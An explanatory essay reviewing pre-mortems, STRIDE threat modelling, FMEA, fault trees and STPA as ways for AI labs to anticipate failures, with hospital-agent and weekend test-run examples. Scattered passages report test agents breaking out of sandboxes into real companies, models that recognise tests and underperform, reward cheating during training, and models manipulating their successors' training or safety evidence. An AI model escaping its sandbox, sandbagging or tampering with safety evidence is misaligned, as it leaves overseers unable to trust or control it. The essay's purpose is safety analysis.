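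The evidence on whether pre-mortems change what people do is more discouraging. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through a year-long video game project. Early on, each team rated its plan, did a pre-mortem and revised the plan. The teams found an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 mitigations, or nearly one mitigation per reason. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branches, yet few teams scaled back their designs. Because all ten teams did the exercise, we can't tell what they would have done without it. But the pattern should worry an AI lab, where the equivalent of a simpler game might be a later launch or a smaller test programme.

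*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some then imagined a bad result and listed reasons for it, while others imagined a good or unspecified result or skipped the exercise. Imagining failure reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But those who imagined failure put more of the blame on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and the groups did not differ in whether they took action to improve their results.

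These were individuals with no team and usually no plan to revise, and a basketball fan who blames luck for a wrong prediction may well be right. The tendency to blame outsiders could still affect a lab. "Our partner misconfigured the environment" is a plausible and comfortable explanation for a break-in, and a team could fill its list with similar reasons. Making someone inside the lab responsible for each reason partly helps, because that person has to ask what the lab could have done about it.

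Only the Michigan Tech researchers measured how a plan turned out. They had 52 Army cadets work in teams on six timed field exercises, using a pre-mortem for half of them and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, the teams committed fewer fouls, showed less fixation, and took no longer to plan or carry out the task. This is small-scale fourth-level evidence. Fouls on a challenge course are frequent enough to count in an afternoon, so the result is weak evidence about rare and severe failures.

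### Pre-mortems about AI

No AI lab appears to have published a pre-mortem of its own work, so outsiders can't tell whether labs use the exercise or what it has changed. A lab might reasonably hesitate to publish a list of ways its product could hurt people.

Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model resembles a pre-mortem in that it set out nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. But the report argued that the risk was very low, while people in a pre-mortem start by assuming that they were wrong. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says the 60-page report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. It also says that working with real deployments exposed important constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, which is a reason not to rely on a paper exercise alone. In October 2026,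 Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and others were running scenarios of a runaway AI (*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). That is closer to a tabletop exercise, in which people rehearse their response to an emergency.

Outside the labs, a Brookings task force on AI and education has built its work around a pre-mortem, as it explains in *The art and science of pre-mortems*. In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published on 15 October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues assume that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has taken place with AI's help, and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might have contributed.

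Casper and colleagues end with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Few pre-mortems offer anything so easy to check, and because the predictions are dated, nobody can later claim to have foreseen more than they did. Unfortunately, the predictions can be fully tested only if an attack happens.

### Pre-mortems by AI models

A language model seems well suited to pre-mortems because it can list reasons for failure in seconds and faces no career risk for naming them. Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with GPT-4's reasons for the same plan. Their qualitative case study can show how the two lists differ but not which would prevent more failures. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) reviews broader research on idea generation, which suggests that models substantially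 increase the number of ideas but often make them less diverse and original. That would be a serious weakness in a pre-mortem, because the valuable reason may be an odd one that only one person thinks of.

Models also seem poor at predicting what their own decisions will depend on. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had models repeatedly forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 other events. They defined a crux as a question on which the forecasts disagreed and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. Separately, they asked a model to name the cruxes beforehand, using several prompts, including a pre-mortem.

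The model's predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than a random shuffle of the same items would have. Before one game, the model named free-throw performance as a possible deciding factor, but the forecasts differed over matters such as how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier match. For the basketball games, the model had read the same scouting reports as the forecasters, so missing information can't explain the failure. The researchers tested whether a model can predict disagreements among forecasts, which is a different skill from predicting why a team will lose. Still, a lab that asks an agent before a task what its choices will depend on has little reason to trust the answer.

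Results are better when a model examines a specific plan. *SIMMER* (2026) is a benchmark of plans that can run in a simulated world. When leading models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 simulated what could go wrong before committing to a plan, immediate failures fell by 73–80% and latent ones by 69–72%. Having these models criticize and revise their own plans without the simulation cut total failures by a little over 40%. Weaker models gained less from the simulation.

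*PreFlect* (2026) presents a method for agents that criticize a plan before acting on it, and warns that such criticism can become unreliable or too speculative without something to ground it. The method therefore gives the agent a list of common planning errors, extracted from tasks that it has sometimes completed and sometimes failed. This probably suits everyday mistakes, which an agent can make thousands of times with little harm, but it offers less help with a failure that has never happened.

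*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained models to list possible harms before answering a question, think through the consequences and then write an answer that avoids them. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness on a test of professional ethics in law, medicine and finance. For one model, Qwen-3-8B, the score fell from 3.12 with no special training to 1.62 with ordinary safety training and 1.22 with the new method. Ordinary safety training alone therefore achieved most of the improvement, though listing harms added some. In simulations of a company whose AI system faces a threat to its autonomy or a conflict of goals, models trained with the full method took no harmful actions in five runs of 100 trials. Ordinary safety training alone cut the rate to 2% or less.

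## Threat modelling: listing who or what could cause harm, and how

In threat modelling, people draw a diagram of the system and ask the same questions about every part of it, whereas a pre-mortem relies on whatever occurs to the people in the room. Computer security specialists have used threat modelling for more than 30 years, usually to find out, before software is finished, how an attacker could break into it.

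The best-known technique is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed and routinely uses on its products. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) divides it into four steps: drawing the system, matching its parts to categories of threat, working out specific threats, and documenting them.

Suppose the hospital company tries this before its AI agent's first run. The team's diagram shows two groups of people outside the system (patients and receptionists), two programs (the booking software and the agent), two databases (live and test) and five arrows for the data that passes between them. The team marks the live appointments as what most needs protecting. It also draws trust boundaries, lines that separate parts of the system with different levels of privilege, including one between the test and live databases. The team then writes down its security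 assumptions, such as "the agent's password opens only the test database".

Next, the team looks for six categories of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE:

| Category | Meaning | Question for the hospital company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | A person or program passes as another | Could a stranger log in as a receptionist? |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or software without permission | Could someone change a booking on its way to the database? |
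| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | If a record disappears, do the logs show who deleted it? |
| Information disclosure | Private information reaches the wrong person | Do real patients' details end up in the test database? |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable to its users | Could a flood of requests stop all bookings? |
| Elevation of privilege | A person or program gains access it should not have | Could the agent get into the live database? |

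Some categories apply only to some parts. For people outside the system, the team considers only spoofing (impersonating someone) and repudiation (denying an action). It considers tampering, disclosure and denial of service for moving or stored data, and all six categories for programs. The hospital company's diagram therefore gives 37 combinations (2 × 2 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 3 + 5 × 3). For each one, the team consults a catalogue of "threat trees", which break the category down into specific attacks, and discards any that its assumptions rule out.

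The team writes up each remaining threat, with the steps an attacker would take and a way to prevent or detect them. It then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, because it can't deal with all of them at once. The agent's access to live data would probably come near the top. The company might respond by giving the agent a password that opens less of the data and having a second person check what the agent opens.

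### How many threats people find

Microsoft had never published figures on how well STRIDE, its threat modelling method, works, so Scandariato and colleagues tested it with 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The students analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. In the first two years of the study, ten teams spent an average of 25 hours each on the task. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and overlooked 39.

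The teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour, not counting the time they spent writing up. In the third year, four teams analysed a more complex version with some security controls already in place, and the rate fell to 0.5. Depending on the year, an average of 19–24% of the threats a team reported were wrong, and teams missed 64–69% of the threats they should have found.

The students didn't find STRIDE especially difficult, and they seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that worked longer did not find more threats. But a nearly complete list was possible, since one team found 53 threats and missed only two, though it also listed 15 wrong ones.

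The researchers counted a threat as overlooked if it was in Microsoft's threat trees, applied to the system and did not appear in the team's report. They could not count kinds of attack missing from the trees, so the true share of overlooked threats may be even higher.

The third-year students also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. At first they assumed the system would know who its users were, and did not address who could delete information. Afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that timed out and login monitoring. Threat modelling may therefore change what people build, but people do better at most tasks on a second attempt, and the researchers called these observations preliminary.

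The choice between versions of STRIDE may matter less than who uses it. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students examine a system either one element at a time or one interaction at a time. The two variants did not differ significantly in the number of correct threats found per hour or in the share of reported threats that were correct, but the study could not show that they were equivalent.

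Starting with the most important assets may make more difference. In ordinary STRIDE, the team finds threats and then ranks them. In the eSTRIDE variant, it first decides which assets matter most, traces them through the diagram and skips much of the rest. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) gave two teams of industry experts, seven people in all, up to six hours to analyse a system for updating a vehicle's software from a phone. The STRIDE team found 12 correct threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13, but eight of the eSTRIDE team's threats were high-priority, compared with four of the STRIDE team's.

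The STRIDE team reported another 15 threats that were too vague to score, such as "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." It also dismissed some places where the other team found a threat, with notes such as "Repudiation is not a problem."

Only one team used each technique, so differences between the teams could easily explain the result. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member, and the technique's inventors were among the researchers. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reported the same pattern across two industrial cases, where both techniques produced the same total number of threats but eSTRIDE produced twice as many high-priority ones. That makes chance a less likely explanation, but there is still little evidence.

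### Estimating what everyone missed

The students' examiners had a catalogue to mark against, but a company analysing a new system doesn't. It can still estimate how many threats it has missed by having two teams work separately to list threats and then comparing the lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Suppose team A finds 20 threats, team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. B found half of A's threats. If B was no better or worse at finding A's threats than at finding any others, it found about half of all the threats there are. Its 15 threats are then about half the total, so the total is about 30. Together the teams found 25 different threats (20 + 15 − 10), so they missed about five. In general, if the teams find *a* and *b* threats with *m* in common, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*.

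In the 2019 industry study, the teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with six in common, which gives an estimated total of 12 × 13 / 6 = 26. Together they found 19, so they missed an estimated seven or so. For high-priority threats alone, the estimate is 4 × 8 / 4 = 8, and the eSTRIDE team found all eight, but there are too few threats for that result to be reassuring.

Small changes in the overlap change the estimate of unseen threats a lot. If A and B had 8 threats in common instead of 10, the estimate would rise from 5 to between 10 and 11, and with 12 in common it would fall to 2. The overlap also depends on whether someone counts "stolen login" and "receptionist's password leaks" as the same threat.

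Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. Suppose a system has 20 obvious threats, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each of two teams finds 22 threats, and between 16 and 17 are on both lists. The formula therefore estimates a total of about 29. Together the teams have found about 27, so they would conclude that about two remain, when about 33 do. Teams that trained on the same catalogue are likely to make this mistake.

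The estimate can also be too high if one team deliberately skips what the other examines, as the eSTRIDE team partly did, because this makes the overlap between their findings too small. For most pairs of teams with similar training, though, the estimate is better treated as a minimum. It can justify looking for more threats when it is high, but it is a poor reason to stop even when it is low.

### Threat modelling in New York

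Long lists of threats are useful only if people act on them. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues followed 25 staff of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. The researchers taught them Center of Gravity, a technique from military strategy. The analyst identifies the asset an objective most depends on, works out what that asset needs to function, and asks what could take those things away.

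Each of the 25 participants had an hour of training, then an hour to apply the technique to their own job. They proposed 147 mitigations. They said a third were new to the organization, just under a third would improve existing measures, and the rest were already in place. Thirty days later, 21 participants said they had put at least one of their mitigations into practice, and 20 were still using ideas from threat modelling in their daily work.

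Over 120 days, the researchers examined logs from measures the organization had introduced because of the exercise. Its technicians had installed 1,331 monitoring sensors in parts of the network they previously could not see well. The sensors detected 541 intrusion attempts, which staff were able to respond to. A second login step prevented attackers from hijacking five privileged accounts. The city also invited outside researchers to spend 24 hours looking for flaws in one of its web services, and it fixed the three they found.

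This is much better evidence than a count of threats, because it shows what people built after using the method. But the study had no control group, so nobody knows what the staff would have done without the method. Many of the measures were standard, and 25 security workers given two free hours and no method might also have proposed a second login step. The participants had also volunteered, and Cyber Command absorbed its predecessor midway through the study, which could itself have prompted changes. A fairer test would have trained half the staff in the method and given the other half the same amount of time to suggest improvements in their own way.

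The number of blocked attacks also doesn't measure the harm avoided. The engineer in charge of the sensors thought all 541 attempts could have succeeded or disrupted a system, but other defences might have stopped some of them.

The staff mostly found gaps in coverage, where the city had not applied protections it already knew about, such as sensors and second login steps. An AI developer that monitors its coding platform but not its test system has the same kind of problem, so threat modelling may help it soonest by finding such gaps.

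### Threat models in AI developers' frameworks

AI developers borrowed the term "threat modelling" from computer security, but they usually apply it more broadly than to a single computer system. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks, describes threat models as plausible pathways by which frontier systems could cause catastrophic harm. The most common involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Only some of the companies consider models that deceive their developers.

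Some pathways to harm involve misuse, such as someone with basic scientific training using a model to make a known biological weapon. Others start with the theft of a model's weights, which lets the thief run the model without the developer's filters. In others, the model itself misbehaves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers all three, including the risk that a model widely used inside an AI company could manipulate its successors' training or the evidence about their safety. The policy also requires Anthropic to explain in regular Risk Reports how it decides which threat models to assess.

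Developers use pathways to harm to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and to judge whether those safeguards are enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company uses threat models that account for its safeguards to estimate how likely severe harm is.

Many companies list the same few threats, but this agreement is weak evidence that the lists are complete. If the lists were independent, the overlap method would suggest that little was missing. But the companies read one another's frameworks, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites both Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

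A list of routes to catastrophe can also leave out failures of the kind that happened in 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe harm, on about the same scale as the state laws on reporting incidents. It applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. An unreleased model that breaks into another company's systems during a test barely falls within that scope, if at all. A STRIDE-style diagram of the test environment would at least have shown someone the boundary between the sandbox and the internet. Developers need both kinds of analysis, because an engineer can't work out which connection to check from a list of catastrophes.

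Listing a threat does not ensure that the safeguard against it is in place. Biological weapons had long been on Anthropic's list, but according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic did not notice a gap in its filters for eleven months.

### When the possible adversary is the system under test

In the hospital company's diagram, the agent is one of the company's own programs, so an ordinary security analyst would assume it does what its makers intended unless someone hijacks it. If the agent itself might act against its developer's wishes, the analyst has to draw a trust boundary around it and treat everything it sends as possibly hostile, including its reports on its own work.

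Testing also becomes harder, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. A firewall can't, so a company that hires people to attack its network can learn something from their failure. The lowest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control describes a model that can recognize a test if prompted and may subtly underperform when told to. In the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. In the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory. Google also tracks whether its models are developing stealth and situational awareness, roughly the ability to hide what they are doing and to understand their circumstances.

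A good result on a safety test could mean that the model is safe or that it recognized the test. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, as Collman and colleagues think developers should. But a lower bound on what a model can do doesn't help measure what it is inclined to do when nobody is testing it.

The adversary also changes with every release. An assumption such as "the model can't find an unknown flaw in our software" may be true in March and false in June, so a threat model for an AI system needs an expiry date. The AI system may also help write the threat model. Anthropic expects that once AI systems can automate research, they may do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and it recommends that developers then consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

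A model does not need malicious aims to cause these harms. A model that breaks out because its task seems to require it may take the same route as one whose goal is to escape, and hazard analysis does not consider intent.

### Lists built from past attacks

Security specialists compile threat catalogues largely from attacks they already know about, so threat modelling may prepare people for past attacks rather than new ones. AI developers have few past attacks to draw on and rely instead on routes to harm that they can describe in advance. Google still bases its thresholds on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* covers a small number of especially salient risks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "doomed" to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail", especially where models act autonomously.

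The usual reply is that categories can generate cases nobody has seen. For example, one of the hospital company's 37 combinations is elevation of privilege by the agent. It is included because the agent is a program and this threat is considered for every program, even if no agent has ever misused a password.

OpenAI's record gives this reply some support. More than a year before OpenAI's models broke out in July 2026, its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* named "Undermining Safeguards" and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as areas that could pose severe risks. OpenAI was still developing threat models for them. It had therefore foreseen the general kind of failure, but naming a category does not identify a specific route that an engineer could block.

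Turning threat categories into specific attack routes takes a lot of work. In a study by Scandariato and colleagues, the students' diagrams averaged about 14 elements in the first two years, and an exhaustive analysis would have produced about 214 threats. The researchers estimated that a single analyst would need up to 26 working days for the largest diagram. The study can't show whether the categories help people find new kinds of attack, because the researchers marked the students against a catalogue of known ones.

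Analysts also apply the categories only to what is on the diagram, and they discard threats that their assumptions rule out. The hospital company's diagram has no arrow from the agent to the live database because the team believes there is no such connection. When elevation of privilege comes up, someone may point to the assumption about the password and move on.

Anthropic's break-ins involved a similar mistake. Anyone who diagrammed the intended setup of the partner's test environments would have left out the internet connection and so missed every threat that depended on it.

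Analysts can partly correct for this by testing their assumptions as well as listing them. For example, the hospital company can try the agent's password on the live database, which doesn't require anyone to imagine a new attack.

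## Hazard analysis: failures that need no attacker

In the hospital company example, four hospitals lose their appointments even though nobody attacks the company, the agent is carrying out its task, and the engineers mean well. Unlike threat modelling, hazard analysis starts with a dangerous state of the system, such as "the agent can change live data". Analysts then look for every way the system could reach that state, including honest mistakes, misunderstandings, and safeguards that work as designed but at the wrong moment.

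Threat modelling and hazard analysis overlap, since a stolen password and a badly scoped one can lead to the same hazard. A lab can also use its threat models to list the hazards it will analyse, as Mylius (2025) suggests in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. But a team that looks only for adversaries can easily overlook a failure like the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

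### Starting from a part or from an accident

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part, or a process step by step, asks how each could fail and traces the effects. The hospital company's backup program, for example, might report success while saving nothing, leaving nothing to restore after a bad deletion. The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, multiplies the three scores, and deals first with the failures above some cut-off. FMEA is especially popular in health care. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 48 of 62 studies used it.

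Multiplying the scores is hard to defend, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. The scores are ranks, and a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4, so their product has no clear meaning. A failure with a severity of 3, a probability of 8 and a detection score of 8 gets 192. So does one with a severity of 8, a probability of 3 and the same detection score, although the first may be a constant nuisance and the second an occasional death. If the team raises both severities by one point, the nuisance rises to 256 and the death only to 216.

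A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The team writes the accident at the top and asks what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, until it reaches events simple enough that it can estimate their probability. Branches meet at an "or" gate if any one cause is enough and at an "and" gate if several must happen together.

The accident "a test agent breaks into a real company and the lab doesn't notice" requires an open internet connection, a break-in and a monitor that misses it. If 1 in 50 environments is open, 1 in 100 runs in an open environment ends in a break-in, and the monitor misses 1 break-in in 20, the chance of the accident per run is 1/50 × 1/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 100,000. This assumes the causes are independent. If whoever left the connection open also forgot to connect the monitor to those environments, the monitor will miss every break-in, and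 the chance rises to 1 in 5,000.

FMEA and fault trees work best for accidents that begin with something breaking. In *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, a presentation to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Thomas (2018) contrasts these with accidents in which no component fails, which Thomas believes have become more common since the 1970s. Thomas quotes a car industry specialist who found that recalls rarely come from failed components. More often, engineers missed a requirement, never checked one, or overlooked an "interaction with supplier". Anthropic's trouble with its partner would fit that description well.

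### How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards of this kind. Thomas, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it out in a 2018 handbook with Nancy Leveson. They treat safety as a problem of control, in which people and programs have to keep a process within limits and can fail because they misunderstand what state it is in. The analysis has four stages:

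1. The team lists the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable, and then the hazards, meaning system states that would lead to a loss if the surroundings were as bad as they could be. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. "The agent can change live data" becomes "the agent must not be able to change live data".
2. It draws the control structure. This diagram shows the controllers (people, teams or programs), the control actions each can take, and the feedback each receives. Every controller has a process model, which is its picture of what it controls and may be wrong or out of date.
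3. For each control action, it asks whether a hazard could follow if the controller doesn't take the action, takes it when it is unsafe, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Each "yes" is an unsafe control action.
4. It works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about. The feedback may have been missing, the process model wrong, or the command sent but never carried out.

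In the third stage, the team doesn't consider whether a safeguard already exists. This differs from STRIDE, in which analysts discard threats that their assumptions rule out. An STPA team at the hospital company would write down "the agent sends a delete command to the live database" even if everyone believed the password made that impossible. In the fourth stage, the team would consider that this belief could be wrong.

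### An example: the order to stop a test run

Suppose a lab plans to run 400 hacking tests over a weekend in environments built by an outside partner. It wants to avoid harming an outside organization and releasing a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has measured. The hazards that could lead to these losses are that a running agent can reach real systems, and that the lab reaches its release date without the results it needs.

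The partner controls the network connections. A program monitors the agents' actions and sends alarms to a duty engineer, who can stop and restart the runs. The head of evaluations sets the schedule and decides who may order a stop. The companies that an escaped agent might harm cannot contact the duty engineer.

| Stop order | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not given | The engineer lets the runs continue after an agent has reached a real system | Agents can reach real systems |
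| Given when not needed | The engineer stops all 400 runs although every agent is still inside its test | The lab lacks results at release |
| Given too late | The engineer stops the runs 90 minutes after the alarm | Agents can reach real systems |
| Lifted too soon | The engineer restarts the runs while some environments are still open | Agents can reach real systems |

The engineer might never order a stop because no alarm goes off. Suppose an agent breaks into a real company's server at two in the morning. The monitoring program logs a success because the test measures break-ins. The engineer believes that every server within reach is a simulation. The partner knows that some environments have a live connection but thinks the lab asked for it, and there is no procedure for telling the engineer, who could stop the run. The lab could require the partner to send its network settings to the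 duty engineer before each run, and could publish a phone number that someone answers at night.

On another night the engineer sees an agent attacking a server with a real bank's name and stops everything. The server is simulated, but the partner never sent its list of simulated servers. The lab loses a weekend of results, and if the release date doesn't move, it releases the model without measuring some of its abilities. After two such stops, the head of evaluations may reasonably decide that the engineer has to ask before stopping anything.

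That rule can delay the next stop. For example, an alarm arrives at 2:10, and this time the break-in is real. The engineer calls the head of evaluations, who is asleep and doesn't call back until 3:00. The head of evaluations asks whether the runs can finish, because the results are due on Monday. The engineer has seen the agent inside a company's database but doesn't know whether the rule allows exceptions, while the head of evaluations knows the rule but hasn't seen the transcript. The engineer finally stops the runs at 3:40. An FMEA of the alarm would not reveal this problem, because the alarm worked. One remedy is to let the engineer stop runs alone and require permission only to restart them.

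On Sunday the partner reports that it has fixed the connection, and the engineer on the next shift restarts the runs. But the partner closed the connection only in the environment where the break-in happened, and 30 others built from the same template still have open connections. The partner didn't know that the lab was about to restart all 400 runs, and the engineer had no list of what the partner had fixed. The lab could require a passing connection test from inside each environment before every restart.

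A training run raises the same four questions, but the information needed to answer them is harder to get. Engineers watch the score used to reward the model, and that score may be rising because the model has learned to cheat on its practice tasks. The score can therefore look best when it is most important to stop the run. If they stop the run late, the model will already have learned to cheat, and a recently saved copy will have too. To restart safely, they need to know when the cheating began so that they can use a copy saved before then.

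### What STPA would add at an AI lab

Mylius wrote the 2025 paper during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI companies' safety frameworks at the time mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but Mylius found no description of a systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius argues that without a systematic method, a company can't be highly certain that it has found every significant risk.

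A released model is surrounded by input filters, output monitors, identity checks and incident procedures, which may each work well alone but badly together. The diagram includes people and teams as well as software, so an analyst can find both organizational and technical causes. The analyst also records which hazard and loss each scenario leads to. If the partner in the example changed its network, the lab could look up the scenarios that depend on the network instead of starting again. If an accident happened, investigators could start from the existing diagram.

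Mylius also sees uses for STPA in work that labs already do. If a safeguard is adequate only while a model lacks some ability, the analysis identifies that ability as one evaluators need to test for. Labs could also base emergency exercises on the scenarios it produces. Splitting the analysis into small, recorded questions would let language models do more of it, though Mylius acknowledges that other researchers consider AI-generated safety arguments still experimental.

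All this takes time. A lab with 50 control actions has 200 questions to answer in the third stage, and if half of them produce three scenarios each, it has 300 scenarios to examine. Mylius answers that a team can pursue only the unsafe actions that lead to the worst losses, although the team still needs a detailed diagram of the whole system.

The main evidence that STPA takes a manageable amount of work comes from a pilot at Google, which applied it to the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Falzone and Thomas, who described the pilot in 2021, judged that an earlier analysis "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That benefit would easily justify the work, but it is a judgment about what would have happened, and one of the two people who made it co-wrote the STPA handbook. Engineers also know a good deal about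 service outages because they are common.

STPA doesn't produce probabilities. Mylius correctly replies that probability estimates can be unreliable for events without precedent, but a lab with 300 scenarios still has to decide what to fix first. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could find the causes it identifies, and recommends a trial before wider adoption. One or two people would apply STPA to a single threat model, compare the results with those from the lab's current methods and record the cost. Someone who already works in system safety could learn enough for this in a few weeks.

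*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to study how people might lose control of AI systems, and cites another 2026 application of STPA to AI by Barrett and colleagues. It derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This requires whoever sets the safeguards to know what the model can do, but test results give only a lower bound. In STPA's terms, the controller's process model is incomplete from the start, so a lab that adopted the constraint would also need to decide how much margin to leave for abilities it hasn't measured.

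### What hazard lists leave out

In the *Fault trees* experiments (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), people were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out of a fault tree. Suppose three causes account for 40% of a system's failures. Someone shown a fault tree without them should add 40 percentage points to the branch marked "all other causes", but in practice people add only part of that. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several explanations and found that the broadest problem was availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

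In the 1978 experiments, a cause also seemed more important when the researchers split it into two branches. A lab that divides biological misuse into five branches and gives "mistakes by a supplier" only one may therefore come to see misuse as the larger danger without learning anything new about either.

Separate teams also produce different lists. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two workshops at a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both used the same facilitators and diagram of the clinic's work. One group spent two hours on a structured "what if" exercise and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a health care version of FMEA and found 72.

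Fewer than half the risks on either list had even a partial match on the other. Of the 12 that the FMEA group rated most serious and wanted to analyse further, none had a full match and seven had no match. Using a version of the overlap method, Potts and colleagues estimated that about 190 risks might exist. If partial matches count as half, the two groups together had found about 110, which would leave about 80 on neither list.

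The groups had different people and different amounts of time, so this is a poor test of which method is better, but it is stronger evidence against relying on one workshop. Even the combined list had obvious gaps. It included little about communication with family doctors and other services, which earlier investigations had identified as a key problem, because the diagram ended at the clinic's boundary. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the clinic took blood samples.

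Teams can disagree even when they use the same method. In an earlier experiment that Potts and colleagues describe, two teams applied FMEA to the same process. They drew similar maps of the process but identified few of the same risks, and they rated the severity of those shared risks differently.

Shebl and colleagues checked lists of possible failures against real incidents. Two teams at large English teaching hospitals had used FMEA to examine how staff prescribed, gave and monitored two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The hospitals' database held 22 relevant incident reports from the three years before, and 13 of them involved kinds of failure the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven involved missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had included. The teams could have identified this failure by checking their own hospitals' records.

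The teams also expected most failures to recur at least monthly, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams' estimates may be more accurate than this comparison suggests, since staff don't report every error. The finding that the teams foresaw 59% of incidents is also rough, because it is based on only 22 incidents.

### Blind tests on nuclear plant designs

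A harder test is to give analysts a real design that is known to have failed, without telling them about the failure. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did this with a system that pumps cooling water into a nuclear reactor. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes the exercise as a blind study of several methods to see which could identify the accident.

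In this system, steam drives a turbine that drives the pump, and a controller opens a valve to admit more steam when the water flow is too low. No component had failed in the past event. According to Thomas, STPA identified the problem, which was that the controller could order the valve to open further when the turbine was already running too fast. The analysts traced this to causes such as an enabling signal that arrived too late or before water was really needed.

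*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) cites EPRI's research as independent evidence that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes. The research is useful evidence that STPA can identify the right risk, the second of the four levels, but one success on one system is weak evidence of how often the method would succeed elsewhere. Thomas's slides also list more than a dozen possible causes for that single unsafe command, and a long enough list will include almost any failure. A fair score would count the entries that turned out not to matter, as Scandariato and colleagues did when they marked students' threats as right or wrong.

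In Thomas's own study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 59 of the commission's staff attended seminars and workshops on STPA. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight people analysed two real nuclear systems without knowing that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked flaws in them. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more were the most consistent.

No group used a different method on the same systems, so some of the success may have come from having new people examine them. The organizers had also chosen systems with flaws to find, and an expert was available to answer questions about the method. The staff thought STPA would complement their existing reviews. They were less sure how much the results depended on the analysts' competence, and said the agency had no criteria for judging competence in STPA.

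### Why no method can certify its own list

A lab can prove that it has asked all four questions about every control action on its diagram, because the diagram has a finite number of arrows. But it can't prove in the same way that no arrows are missing, because it has no complete list of everything that could affect the real system to check the diagram against.

Running a second method gives the lab another list of hazards, based on a different diagram with its own boundary. If the lists differ, at least one is incomplete, but matching lists may both omit the same hazard because the teams share a blind spot, as both groups did at the London clinic. Past incidents can also expose an omission, but they can't show that nothing else is missing.

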